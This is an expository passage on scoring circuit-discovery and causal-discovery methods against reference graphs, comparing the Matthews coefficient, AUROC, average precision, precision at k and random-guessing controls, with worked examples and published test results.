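Chicco and Jurman argue that researchers should use the Matthews coefficient instead of accuracy and F1, because it is high only when a classifier does well on both positives and negatives and both kinds of prediction are reliable. In their leading example, 91 of 100 patients are sick, and a classifier labels 99 of them sick, including all 9 healthy ones. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its Matthews coefficient is −0.03. They repeated the advice in *Comment on "Using genomic data and machine learning to predict antibiotic resistance"* (Chicco and Jurman, 2025), which criticises a tutorial for recommending accuracy and F1.

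Most cases in that example are positive, whereas most candidates for a circuit are negative. In another of Chicco and Jurman's examples, 11 of 100 patients are sick, and the classifier finds 2 of them with one false alarm. F1 is 0.29 and the Matthews correlation is 0.31, and Chicco and Jurman count both as informative. Their argument against accuracy applies fully to circuits, but their argument against F1 applies mainly when positives are common.

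Critics have replied that the Matthews coefficient also depends on how common positives are. *On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (2020) reports that the coefficient deteriorates seriously on imbalanced data and concludes that it is unsuitable for such data. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, traces many misreadings of Matthews and similar scores to changes in prevalence and to errors in the reference standard. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) considers the coefficient reliable on imbalanced data but notes that its dependence on prevalence makes scores harder to compare between datasets.

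Chicco and colleagues concede that the Matthews coefficient depends on how common positives are. In their example, a classifier that correctly labels 80% of positives and 80% of negatives has a coefficient of 0.6 when half the cases are positive and 0.3 when 5% are, while its informedness is 0.6 both times. They therefore advise using informedness to compare classifiers across datasets, and say that only informedness measures how far a classifier is from guessing. If a student copies the correct answers to half of a yes-or-no exam and guesses the rest, informedness averages 0.5, however many of the correct answers are "yes".

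Whether the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 is a defect depends on what the score is for. The classifier has not changed, but its precision has dropped from 80% to 17%. This matters to readers of a circuit diagram because they rely on the classifier's positive predictions.

The advice to compare by informedness also depends on a method's false-positive rate staying the same across datasets. If the broad method kept its true-positive rate of 75% and false-positive rate of 3.3% on the padded model with 79,800 candidate edges, it would return 15 correct edges and about 2,600 wrong ones. Its informedness would still be 0.72, but its Matthews coefficient would be 0.06.

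## ROC and precision-recall curves for ranked edges

Accuracy, F1, kappa and the Matthews coefficient all compare two finished graphs. Many discovery methods instead give every candidate edge a score, such as a gradient-based estimate of its effect, and leave the researcher to choose the threshold for keeping an edge. Lowering the threshold usually adds both correct and wrong edges. Saint-Antoine and Singh (2019), in *Evaluating Pruning Methods in Gene Network Inference*, observe that no threshold is right for every purpose, because experiments differ in how much a missed edge or a false one matters. ROC and precision-recall curves therefore show a method's performance at every threshold, and the area under either curve can summarize that performance in one number.

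### Drawing the curves

Suppose a method scores the gas grill's 21 candidate arrows, and the six real ones come out in positions 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 12. The evaluator goes down the list, adds one arrow at a time to the discovered graph, and recounts the true and false positives. Each time the list reaches a real arrow, the counts are:

| Position | Real arrows so far | False arrows so far | Recall (true-positive rate) | False-positive rate | Precision |
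|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It starts at the empty graph, where both rates are 0, and ends at the complete graph, where both are 1. Each real arrow added moves the curve up by 1/6, and each false one moves it right by 1/15. The precision-recall curve ends at a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the density, here 6/21.

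AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. The grill example has 6 × 15 = 90 pairs of a true and a false edge. The ranking orders 11 of them wrongly, so its AUROC is 79/90, or 0.88. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, note that AUROC equals the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group's values tend to be larger than another's.

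Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve. It is the mean of the precision values at the positions of the true edges, so for the grill it is the mean of the last column, 0.78. A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5 and an expected average precision of about 0.38.

### Where true negatives enter

If a true edge is in position r and f false edges are above it, the precision at that point is 1 − f/r. Both scores can then be written as averages over the true edges:

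AUROC = 1 − average of f/(N − E)

average precision = 1 − average of f/r

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this relationship, where AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Both scores count the false edges ranked above each true edge. AUROC divides that count by the total number of absent edges in the graph, while average precision divides it by the number of edges ranked at or above the true edge.

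True negatives therefore affect AUROC through its denominator. If the evaluator in the grill example also counts the 21 backward arrows, and the method ranks them all last, the number of absent arrows rises from 15 to 36. AUROC rises from 0.88 to 0.95, while average precision stays at 0.78.

In the padded model, with 79,800 candidate edges and 20 true ones, the effect is much larger. Suppose 780 false edges outrank every true one. Each true edge is still above 79,000 of the 79,780 absent edges, so AUROC is 0.99. A researcher who worked down the list would check 780 wrong edges before finding a correct one, and precision would be only 2.5% when the last true edge was reached. A different ranking of the same edges can have exactly the same AUROC:

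| Order of the edges | AUROC | Average precision | True edges in the top 20 | Edges to check to find all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 false, then 20 true | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 800 |
| 10 true, then 1,560 false, then 10 true | 0.99 | 0.50 | 10 | 1,580 |

Average precision is much higher for the ranking with ten true edges at the top. But someone who needed the entire circuit would prefer the other ranking, because finding every true edge would take about half as many checks.

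### AUROC from a single graph

Some evaluations report an AUROC even though the method returned only one graph. Rehak and colleagues describe how: the evaluator draws straight lines from the empty graph to the discovered graph and on to the complete graph, and measures the area underneath. The area consists of a triangle and a trapezium:

½ × FPR × TPR + ½ × (1 − FPR)(1 + TPR) = ½(1 + TPR − FPR)

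When a ROC curve has only one measured point, the area under it equals balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true-positive rate and one minus the false-positive rate. In Rehak and colleagues' test on the Sachs protein data, for instance, a hill-climbing algorithm had a true-positive rate of 0.53 and a false-positive rate of 0.09, which gives the 0.72 they list as its AUROC.

An AUROC of this kind, like balanced accuracy, can stay high when many edges are wrong. The earlier graph with 9 of 10 real edges and 100 false ones would get 0.94, although its precision is 8%. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024), which defends AUROC, argues that it cannot be computed from one set of four counts because it is meant to describe all possible thresholds. Yet *Immune Centroids Oversampling Method for Binary Classification* gives the single-threshold formula as the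 way to compute it. Because both calculations are called AUROC, a reader needs to know whether a value came from ranked scores or from one graph.

### Thresholds, ties and interpolation

Treating a single graph as a ranking amounts to giving all its edges one score and all the omitted edges another. Methods that do rank edges can also produce ties, for example when they set many weak effects to zero. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, describe three ways to handle a tied group: count its true members first, count its false members first, or draw a straight line across the group on the ROC curve. For the broad graph of the worked example (15 of 40 edges correct, with 20 real edges among 780), these give very different areas:

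| Order within tied groups | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| True edges first | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Whole group at once | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| False edges first | 0.73 | 0.18 |

In the middle row, AUROC counts each tied pair as half right, and average precision uses the precision after the whole group of tied edges. The top row could arise by accident if the reference edges come first in a data file and the software keeps tied edges in file order. The score would then include information that did not come from the method.

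Using few thresholds has a similar effect, because edges with scores between two thresholds count as tied. Suppose the cautious graph (6 of 8 edges correct) and the broad graph come from the same method at a high and a low threshold. Average precision is 0.40 with both graphs on the curve and 0.29 with only the broad graph, while AUROC is 0.86 in both cases. A method evaluated at more thresholds can therefore have a higher average precision without ranking the edges any better.

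A straight line correctly interpolates between two points on the ROC curve, but usually not on the precision-recall curve. Davis and Goadrich explain that the evaluator should interpolate the counts of true and false positives and recompute precision from them. If one point has 5 true and 5 false positives and the next has 10 true and 30 false, each extra true positive between them adds five false positives. At 7 true positives there are 15 false positives, so precision is 0.32, whereas a straight line would give 0.40.

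Large gaps between measured points make the error worse. In another of their examples, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, the only measured point has perfect precision at a recall of 0.02. Correct interpolation gives an area of 0.031, while a straight line to the end of the curve gives 0.50. Average precision avoids this error because it doesn't interpolate, so it may differ from the area under the precision-recall curve for the same scores.

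### Baselines and density

Random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5 at any density. Its expected average precision is about equal to the density in large graphs and higher in small ones, where an occasional true edge near the top adds a lot. Random rankings score 0.38 on average for the grill, whose density is 0.29, and 0.033 in the worked example, whose density is 0.026. The lowest possible average precision also depends on density. If half of ten candidate edges are true, a ranking that puts all the false ones first still has an average precision of 0.35.

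*CausalDynamics* (Herdeanu, Buch and colleagues, 2025), a causal-discovery benchmark, shows how graph density affects published scores. The neural Granger causality method had an AUROC of about 0.50 throughout, so its rankings were no better than chance. Its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was 0.16 on networks of ten coupled systems, 0.68 on simple three-variable systems and 0.81 on a climate model, mostly reflecting the density of the graphs. Another method, PCMCI+, had an AUPRC of 0.27 on the coupled systems and 0.88 on the climate model, but its AUROC was almost the same on both, at 0.68 and 0.69.

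Printing the baseline next to the score prevents the worst misreadings, but no simple correction makes average precision comparable between graphs. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example of a classifier with an AUROC of 0.934 in each of two groups of patients. Its average precision is 0.918 in the group where half the patients are positive and 0.463 in the group where 5% are. Dividing by the baselines gives 1.8 and 9.3, so the classifier appears better in the group with fewer positives. Rescaling so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, as kappa does, gives 0.84 and 0.43, so it appears worse in that group. Subtracting the baselines happens to give nearly equal values in this example.

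Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tested all three corrections on simulated classifiers, and none removed the effect of density. The size of the effect depends on where in the ranking a classifier makes its mistakes, so classifiers that make mistakes in different places need different corrections.

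### The dispute over class imbalance

Many researchers prefer the precision-recall curve when positives are rare. Davis and Goadrich argued that ROC curves can then give an "overly optimistic view", because a large increase in false positives barely changes the false-positive rate. In their example, the ROC curves of two cancer-detection algorithms looked about equally good, but one algorithm was clearly better on the precision-recall curve.

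Davis and Goadrich proved that, on a fixed dataset, one method's ROC curve is on or above another's at every point if and only if the same is true of their precision-recall curves. The areas under the two kinds of curve can rank two methods differently only when the curves cross, but the disagreement can then be large. With 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, they constructed one ranking with an AUROC of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514, and another with an AUROC of 0.875 and a precision-recall area of 0.038. The ranking with the lower AUROC had more than half of the positives near the top.

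Saito and Rehmsmeier found the same kind of reversal in real data. They compared programs that search a worm genome for microRNA genes, using 13,555 candidates, of which 111 were microRNA genes. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but its precision-recall area was only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 and a precision-recall area of 0.106. Both programs were well above the precision-recall baseline of 0.008, but most of their top candidates would have been false, which is not apparent from an AUROC of 0.886.

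Researchers who infer gene networks face nearly the same problem as circuit researchers because they also rank a huge number of possible edges. DREAM5, a gene network inference competition, scores entries by both AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. Saint-Antoine and Singh used its networks to test pruning, which deletes an edge if an indirect route through a third gene could explain it. On a simulated network of 1,643 genes, pruning lowered the AUROC of the ARACNE algorithm from 0.730 to 0.655 but raised its precision-recall area from 0.187 to 0.227. Pruning made the top of the ranked list more precise, but it also deleted real edges, which lowered precision at medium and high recall. In the other five tests, which used two more networks and a second algorithm, pruning lowered both areas.

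Some researchers question the general preference for the area under the precision-recall curve. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called this area better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim. The most common wrong citation was Davis and Goadrich, who argued about what a reader can see in the curves rather than about the areas under them.

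McDermott and colleagues instead attribute the difference between the two areas to which ranking mistakes each penalises most. Swapping two neighbouring edges that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it raises the precision-recall area more near the top. In the grill's ranking, moving a real arrow from position 4 to 3 or from position 12 to 11 adds 0.011 to AUROC. The first move adds 0.042 to average precision, and the second adds 0.008. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend the precision-recall area for choosing a few candidates for expensive tests, such as molecules for drug trials, and AUROC when missing a real case has serious consequences or when nobody knows yet how the ranking will be used.

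They also warn that the precision-recall area can favour groups with a higher share of positives. In their simulations, one group had 5% positives and the other 1%. Optimising the ranking for AUROC helped both groups about equally, while optimising it for the precision-recall area mainly helped the 5% group. A dense circuit could be favoured in the same way if an evaluator pooled its edges with those of a sparse circuit into one ranking.

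Richardson and colleagues defend AUROC because it stays the same when only the proportion of positives changes. They drew scores for positives and negatives from fixed distributions and varied the ratio from 1:1 to 1:99. AUROC was constant, while the precision-recall area changed drastically. In their view, AUROC does not conceal poor performance on rare positives. It measures how well the scores separate the two classes, and precision can be recovered from the ROC curve and the density d:

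precision = d × TPR/[d × TPR + (1 − d) × FPR]

At the same point on the ROC curve, one simulated classifier had a precision of 0.87 when there were nine negatives per positive and 0.39 when there were 99.

This defence depends on the added negatives being as hard to reject as the original ones. Richardson and colleagues tested this with a program that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target. When they added only negatives that scored below every positive, AUROC rose and the precision-recall area stayed the same. When they added randomly chosen negatives, AUROC stayed the same and the precision-recall area fell. They consider the rise in AUROC correct because the classifier's task is easier.

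For a circuit, that rise in AUROC is a drawback because the evaluator can make the task easier just by counting more edges. Edges between idle components should have almost no effect on the output, so a reasonable method will rank most of them at the bottom. An AUROC of 0.99 on a large model may therefore mean little more than that the method recognised idle components. However, if the method's noise is as large on those edges as on any others, adding them lowers average precision and leaves AUROC unchanged, so the choice of candidate edges can affect either measure.

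AUROC measures how often a method ranks a true edge above an arbitrary absent one, which is useful for comparing how well scores separate the two classes when the absent edges are similarly difficult. Average precision is the fraction of correct edges among those ranked at or above a true edge, averaged over all true edges. It depends on the graph's density and is closer to what a reader of a circuit needs to know. Causal-discovery papers often report both, as Wu, Bao and colleagues (2024) do in *Sample, estimate, aggregate*. On the Sachs data, one version of their method had an average precision of 0.49 and an AUROC of 0.71, while a version of a rival method, AVICI, had 0.35 and 0.78, so the two metrics ranked the methods in opposite order.

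### Precision at a fixed number of edges

A researcher who can test only 20 edges does not need to know how well a method ranks the other 79,780. Precision at k is the share of the top k edges that are correct, so idle edges at the bottom of the list do not affect it. Its baseline is the density, and when k is larger than the number of real edges, E, its highest possible value is E/k. When k equals E, precision, recall and F1 are all the same.

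Wu and colleagues report precision and recall for a network of 622 genes. Their method predicted 2,834 edges with a precision of 0.838, so about 2,375 were correct. Recall was only 0.093, but the list would still be a reliable starting point for experiments. With smaller batches of data, recall rose slightly to 0.109, but precision fell to 0.491.

Richardson and colleagues consider a similar case where a laboratory can test 100 of 100,000 antibody sequences. They suggest measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate of 0.1. But if nearly all the sequences are negatives, that range includes up to about 10,000 false positives, a hundred times as many sequences as the laboratory can test. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) uses a much stricter rule of thumb, that the false-positive rate should be no higher than the imbalance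 of the data. If imbalance here means density, the limit in the padded model would be about 20 false edges, as many as there are true ones.

The weakness of precision at k is that the result depends on k. One of the padded model's two rankings has ten true edges at the top. Its precision at k = 20 is 50%, against 0% for the other ranking, but at k = 800 it is lower, at 1.25% against 2.5%. An evaluator who picks k after seeing the scores can therefore choose which ranking scores higher, which is a reason to fix k in advance from the number of edges someone will actually test.

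## Comparing a score with random guessing

Whether a score is high depends on what random guessing would score on the same graph. Petersen therefore argues that evaluations of causal-discovery algorithms should include a negative control, which is a comparison condition that can't affect the outcome. To test a fertiliser, for example, a researcher leaves one plot of seeds without it. Most papers instead compare a new algorithm with older ones, which is like testing one fertiliser against another without finding out whether either works. The simplest negative control for a discovered graph is a graph with the same number of edges placed at random.

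### How many guesses are correct

Suppose there are N candidate edges, the reference graph has E of them, and someone picks P different edges at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. All C(N, P) possible picks are equally likely. A pick with exactly t correct edges combines t of the E real edges with P − t of the N − E absent ones, so the probability of t correct edges is

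Pr(TP = t) = C(E, t) × C(N − E, P − t)/C(N, P).

When P edges are picked at random from N possible edges, of which E are real, the number of true positives (TP) follows a hypergeometric distribution. Each picked edge has an E/N chance of being real, so the expected number of true positives is PE/N. With N, E and P fixed, TP determines the other three counts, and each score below is a linear function of TP. Replacing TP with PE/N therefore gives the score's expected value. The last two columns compare 40 random edges with the broad graph from the worked example, where 15 of the 40 picked edges are correct and 20 of the 780 possible edges are real.

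| Score | Expected value under guessing | 40 random edges | Broad graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | E/N | 0.026 | 0.375 |
| Recall | P/N | 0.051 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 2PE/[N(P + E)] | 0.034 | 0.50 |
| Negative predictive value | 1 − E/N | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| Specificity | 1 − P/N | 0.949 | 0.967 |
| Accuracy | 1 − (P + E − 2PE/N)/N | 0.926 | 0.962 |

With random guessing, expected precision equals the density of the reference graph, and expected recall equals the density of the discovered graph. Guessing more edges raises expected recall without lowering expected precision, so expected F1 rises until the discovered graph is complete. F1 still stays low on a sparse circuit, and in the worked example even the complete graph has an F1 of only 0.05. The last three scores count true negatives, and random guessing gets more than 0.92 on all of them.

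Precision and recall are much less effective at exposing random guessing on dense graphs. In Petersen's main example, the true graph has five variables and 8 of the 10 possible edges. She drew 1,000 random graphs with 7 edges each and scored them on which variables they connected. Their median precision was 0.86 and their median recall was 0.75. She notes that these scores are not far from what established algorithms achieve on simulated data.

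These values follow from the formula. Only two pairs of variables are unconnected in the true graph, so any graph with 7 edges has at least 5 correct ones. A random guess has 5, 6 or 7 correct edges with probabilities 56/120, 56/120 and 8/120, so one guess in 15 has perfect precision. The median is 6 correct edges, which gives a precision of 6/7 and a recall of 6/8.

### An exact test

Petersen uses the distribution to test whether a graph has more correct edges than guessing would explain. The p-value is the probability that P random edges would include at least as many correct ones as the discovered graph. This is a one-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two-by-two tables. Testing precision, recall and F1 separately would add nothing, since all three depend on the same number of true positives.

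A study of 3,145 Danish men looked for causes of depression and heart disease. Two experts drew a causal graph of 22 variables from existing research, and an algorithm called temporal PC produced another from the data. The researchers set the algorithm to return as many edges as the experts had drawn, so each graph had 30 of the 231 possible edges. The graphs shared 10 edges, whereas random guessing would give 3.9 on average, and a test against random guessing gave a p-value of 0.002.

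The accuracy for the same comparison is 191/231, or 83%, because it also counts the 181 edges absent from both graphs. An empty graph would score 87%, and a graph with 30 random edges would score about 77%. Readers therefore can't tell from the 83% that the algorithm found more than twice as many of the experts' edges as guessing would, or that two thirds of the algorithm's edges were missing from the experts' graph.

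For the graphs in the worked example, the test gives:

| Discovered graph | Correct edges | Expected from guessing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 of 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cautious | 6 of 8 | 0.2 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Broad | 15 of 40 | 1.0 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Complete | 20 of 780 | 20 | 1 |

Both methods do much better than random guessing, even the broad one, which has lower accuracy than the empty graph. The empty graph and the complete graph get the worst possible p-value, 1, because a random guess with the same number of edges is always the same graph and gets the same score.

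### Five algorithms on the Sachs data

No simple formula gives the distribution under guessing for scores that depend on edge direction, because one arrow in an acyclic graph can rule out others, so the guesses are not independent. Petersen estimates the distribution by simulation. She ran five algorithms on the Sachs protein data, which has 11 variables and 20 edges in its reference graph. For each algorithm, she drew 1,000 random graphs with the same number of edges as the algorithm's graph, then compared the algorithm's SHD with theirs. A lower SHD is better. The last row of the table adds the empty graph.

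| Algorithm | Edges | SHD | Mean SHD of random graphs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 16 | 22 | 27.1 | 0.050 |
| PC | 24 | 23 | 31.5 | 0.001 |
| LiNGAM | 33 | 30 | 34.4 | 0.083 |
| GES | 30 | 30 | 34.2 | 0.114 |
| BOSS | 32 | 35 | 35.2 | 0.510 |
| Empty graph | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

NOTEARS has the lowest SHD of the five algorithms, but PC has the lowest p-value. PC returned eight more edges than NOTEARS, and random graphs with as many edges as PC's have a much higher SHD, so an SHD of 23 is harder to reach by chance. LiNGAM and GES have the same SHD but different p-values. BOSS did about as well as random guessing.

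The empty graph ranks last by p-value despite its lower SHD. Petersen concludes that an algorithm may get a lower SHD only because of how many edges it returns. She recommends either tuning algorithms to return the same number of edges before comparing them, or ranking them by p-value.

SHD should still be compared with the empty graph as well as with a matched random graph. All five algorithms have a lower SHD than the average for their matched random graphs, but none has a lower SHD than the empty graph. The random baseline shows whether a method found real structure, and the empty baseline shows whether its correct edges outnumber its wrong ones.

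### PC on sparse and dense graphs

Petersen also tested PC on simulated data with 10 variables and 400 observations. The true graphs had either 15 or 30 of the 45 possible edges. PC tends to return too few edges when the true graph is dense, and here it returned 13.3 on average for the dense graphs and 11.5 for the sparse ones. Each random graph had a number of edges drawn from those that PC had returned. Precision and recall in this table ignore the direction of edges:

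| Score | Sparse: PC | Sparse: guessing | p | Dense: PC | Dense: guessing | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHD | 10.1 | 21.3 | 0.002 | 27.3 | 31.2 | 0.202 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.000 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.122 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.245 |
| Precision of directions | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.273 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.360 |

PC's precision is nearly the same in both cases (0.90 and 0.85), but guessing gets 0.33 on the sparse graphs and 0.66 on the dense ones, as the formula predicts. Reporting only PC's scores would hide most of the difference in how far it beats guessing. Even on the sparse graphs, the scores for direction did not reliably distinguish PC from guessing. They varied widely between runs, and Petersen suggests that they may not be very useful in this setting.

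Each p-value here is the share of runs in which a random graph scored at least as well as PC, so 0.122 means that guessing matched or beat PC's precision in about one run in eight. The dense results show that you can't tell much about PC's quality from a single run, but they don't show that PC is no better than guessing, since PC still had the higher average.

*Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) adopts Petersen's control and calls this share a comparison frequency, a more accurate name. In several settings with 10 variables and 1,000 runs each, random graphs with the same number of edges as the new method's graph matched or beat its SHD at most 0.7% of the time. The paper also compares some of its results with the empty graph.

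### What a small p-value leaves open

A graph can pass the exact test and still be mostly wrong. In the worked example, a graph with 4 correct edges and 36 false ones has a p-value of 0.016. Larger graphs can pass with even lower precision. Against the hand-traced circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 random edges would include about 32 correct ones. A method that found 43 correct edges out of 1,000 would have a p-value below 0.05 with a precision of 4.3%. Reports should therefore give the observed and expected numbers of correct edges next to the p-value.

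Idle components also make random guessing easier to beat. Suppose a discovered graph has 40 edges, of which one is correct. With 780 candidate edges, its p-value is 0.66, because guessing usually does at least as well. With the 79,800 candidates of the padded model, the same graph has a p-value of 0.01, because nearly all random guesses now involve idle components. True negatives therefore affect the test through the choice of candidate edges, just as they affect accuracy.

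Petersen accepts that completely random placement is a very crude assumption and says that an algorithm should do markedly better than guessing, not just significantly better. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) shows that a related test can be easy to pass. The test checks whether a graph fits the independences in the data better than the same graph with its variables shuffled. In one experiment, most of the graphs that an algorithm had learned from simulated data passed. The paper suggests that this is because the graphs were learned from the same data used to test them, so they naturally fit it better than a random graph does. Petersen discusses the same problem and proposes learning the graph from one part of the data and testing it on another.

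The exact test also treats the number of discovered edges as fixed, which some researchers may dispute. Petersen argues that most algorithms have a setting, such as a significance level, that in practice determines how many edges they return. Researchers usually leave this setting at a conventional value or choose it from outside knowledge. If an algorithm instead estimates the right number of edges from the data, the hypergeometric result no longer holds, and she recommends simulation with varying numbers of edges.

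Fixing the number of edges also means that a method gets no credit for returning the right number. If the reference graph is empty and a method correctly returns no edges, its p-value is 1. This matters less for most circuit-discovery methods, where the researcher sets a threshold or an edge budget. But if the researcher tries ten thresholds and reports the lowest p-value, the method gets ten attempts and the random guesser gets only one.

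### Stronger controls for circuits

A method can beat uniform random guessing by identifying which components matter, even if it doesn't learn how they are connected. Suppose the 20 edges of the reference circuit all run between 12 of the 40 components. A method that identified those 12 but guessed 20 edges between them would choose from 66 candidates instead of 780, and about 6 of its edges would be correct. The exact test over all 780 candidates gives this result a p-value of about 4 in a million. A stricter control would place random edges only between components that the discovered graph uses. Its expected precision would be 20/66, or about 30%, so 6 correct edges would be no better than chance.

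Random edges also rarely form a path from input to output. In the worked example, with the first component as the input and the last as the output, fewer than 7% of random graphs with 20 edges contain such a path. A graph without one can score above zero on edge overlap, but it can hardly carry out a task. This is a serious weakness of random graphs as a baseline when researchers compare circuits by faithfulness, which is how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled or corrupted.

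*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares circuits in four models with randomly sampled edges. At the size where each discovered circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, its faithfulness was 86 to 94 percentage points higher than the random circuit's. The random circuits restored almost nothing, so an arbitrary set of edges of that size is not enough. The comparison doesn't show that the chosen edges are better than other connected ones.

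Real methods can also fail because the edges they select don't connect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that methods which rank edges independently can return disconnected sets. In the paper's larger models, the gradient-based method EAP-IG recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC, which tests edges one by one, recovered 79% to 99% with circuits of the same size. A random graph made of complete paths from input to output is therefore a fairer baseline than edges picked individually at random.

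The chance level for faithfulness is not always near zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Random circuits can score much higher when they include a large share of a small model. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a model that classifies sprays of particles from collisions and identified a circuit containing 6 of its 16 attention heads. The circuit had an area under the ROC curve of 0.953 on the classification task, while 200 random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and eight of those sets did at least as well as the circuit. The paper concludes that the circuit is better than typical sets of that size but not uniquely good.

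Another control is to run the same discovery method on a network that cannot contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found seemingly meaningful activity in a dead fish. It reviews evidence that many interpretability methods, including circuit discovery, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and it recommends comparing each finding with results from such networks. This need not take much compute. Twenty control networks can be enough to get a p-value below 0.05, because the lowest possible p-value with B control networks is 1/(B + 1).

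Comparing a score with that of random edges tests whether the choice of edges matters. To test whether the result depends on what the model has learned, an evaluator could run circuit discovery on untrained copies of the model and compare the resulting graphs with the reference circuit. If these graphs agreed with the reference circuit as well as the trained model's graph did, the method would be responding to the architecture.

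*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested a method that looks for readable features in a model's internal values on both trained and untrained language models. Three trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and untrained versions scored between 0.60 and 0.68. Random guessing scores 0.50, so part of what the method measured was there before training. The paper attributes this part to similarities between the input representations of words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests harder controls, such as resetting only one block of the network or using a partly trained copy. It describes outperforming a random network as a weak test, because several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour can all pass.

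### Tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits that researchers often use as references. Two were Tracr circuits. People had found the other four by hand, two in GPT-2 Small (indirect object identification and Greater-Than) and two in small transformers (induction, which repeats an earlier sequence, and docstring, which completes the documentation of Python code).

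Three strict tests compared each circuit with an ideal. Equivalence means that the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better on a random example. Independence means that, once the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest of the network should be unrelated to that of the full model. Minimality means that removing any edge of the circuit should have a larger effect than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

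| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The failures on minimality were large. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit without making it less faithful, and about 20% of the edges of the indirect object identification circuit with little effect. A pass on equivalence or independence is weaker evidence than a failure, because it only means the test found no significant departure from the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not study how often these two tests miss a real departure.

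They also compared the four hand-found circuits with random circuits, which they built by adding random routes from input to output until the circuit had enough edges. At each size, they drew 100 random circuits and tested whether the published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of them. The circuits for indirect object identification and Greater-Than passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) ran a similar test on circuits found by an automated method, but lowered the threshold to 80%. Its circuits for indirect object identification and Greater-Than passed against random circuits of up to about 60% of the model's size.

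Random circuits can be this large and still perform worse than the published circuit because leaving out a few essential edges may be enough to break the behaviour. If a published circuit contained everything the task needs and nothing else, a random circuit should match its performance only by including the whole published circuit. Shi and colleagues found that the induction circuit fitted this prediction better than the docstring circuit did.

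Removing circuits gave less clear results. Removing any of the four published circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit no longer passed the test. For indirect object identification and Greater-Than, removing the published circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, but not when they set activations to zero. They conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

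The two GPT-2 Small circuits therefore outperform random circuits many times their size but fail every strict test. Even a circuit that does far better than chance may not be the only one that works. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different edges, but circuits extracted for one frequency range also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

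## What circuit-discovery evaluations report

Researchers score automated circuit-discovery methods by how well they recover known circuits. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues treated this task as classification, and most later evaluations have done the same. Each edge of the model is positive if it belongs to the known circuit and negative otherwise, and ROC curves show how well a method separates the two. An empty graph gets no credit on an ROC curve, so these evaluations avoid the inflation that true negatives cause in plain accuracy. They still have a milder problem, because a method can have a high AUROC even when about half of its highest-ranked edges are wrong.

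### ACDC and its ROC curves

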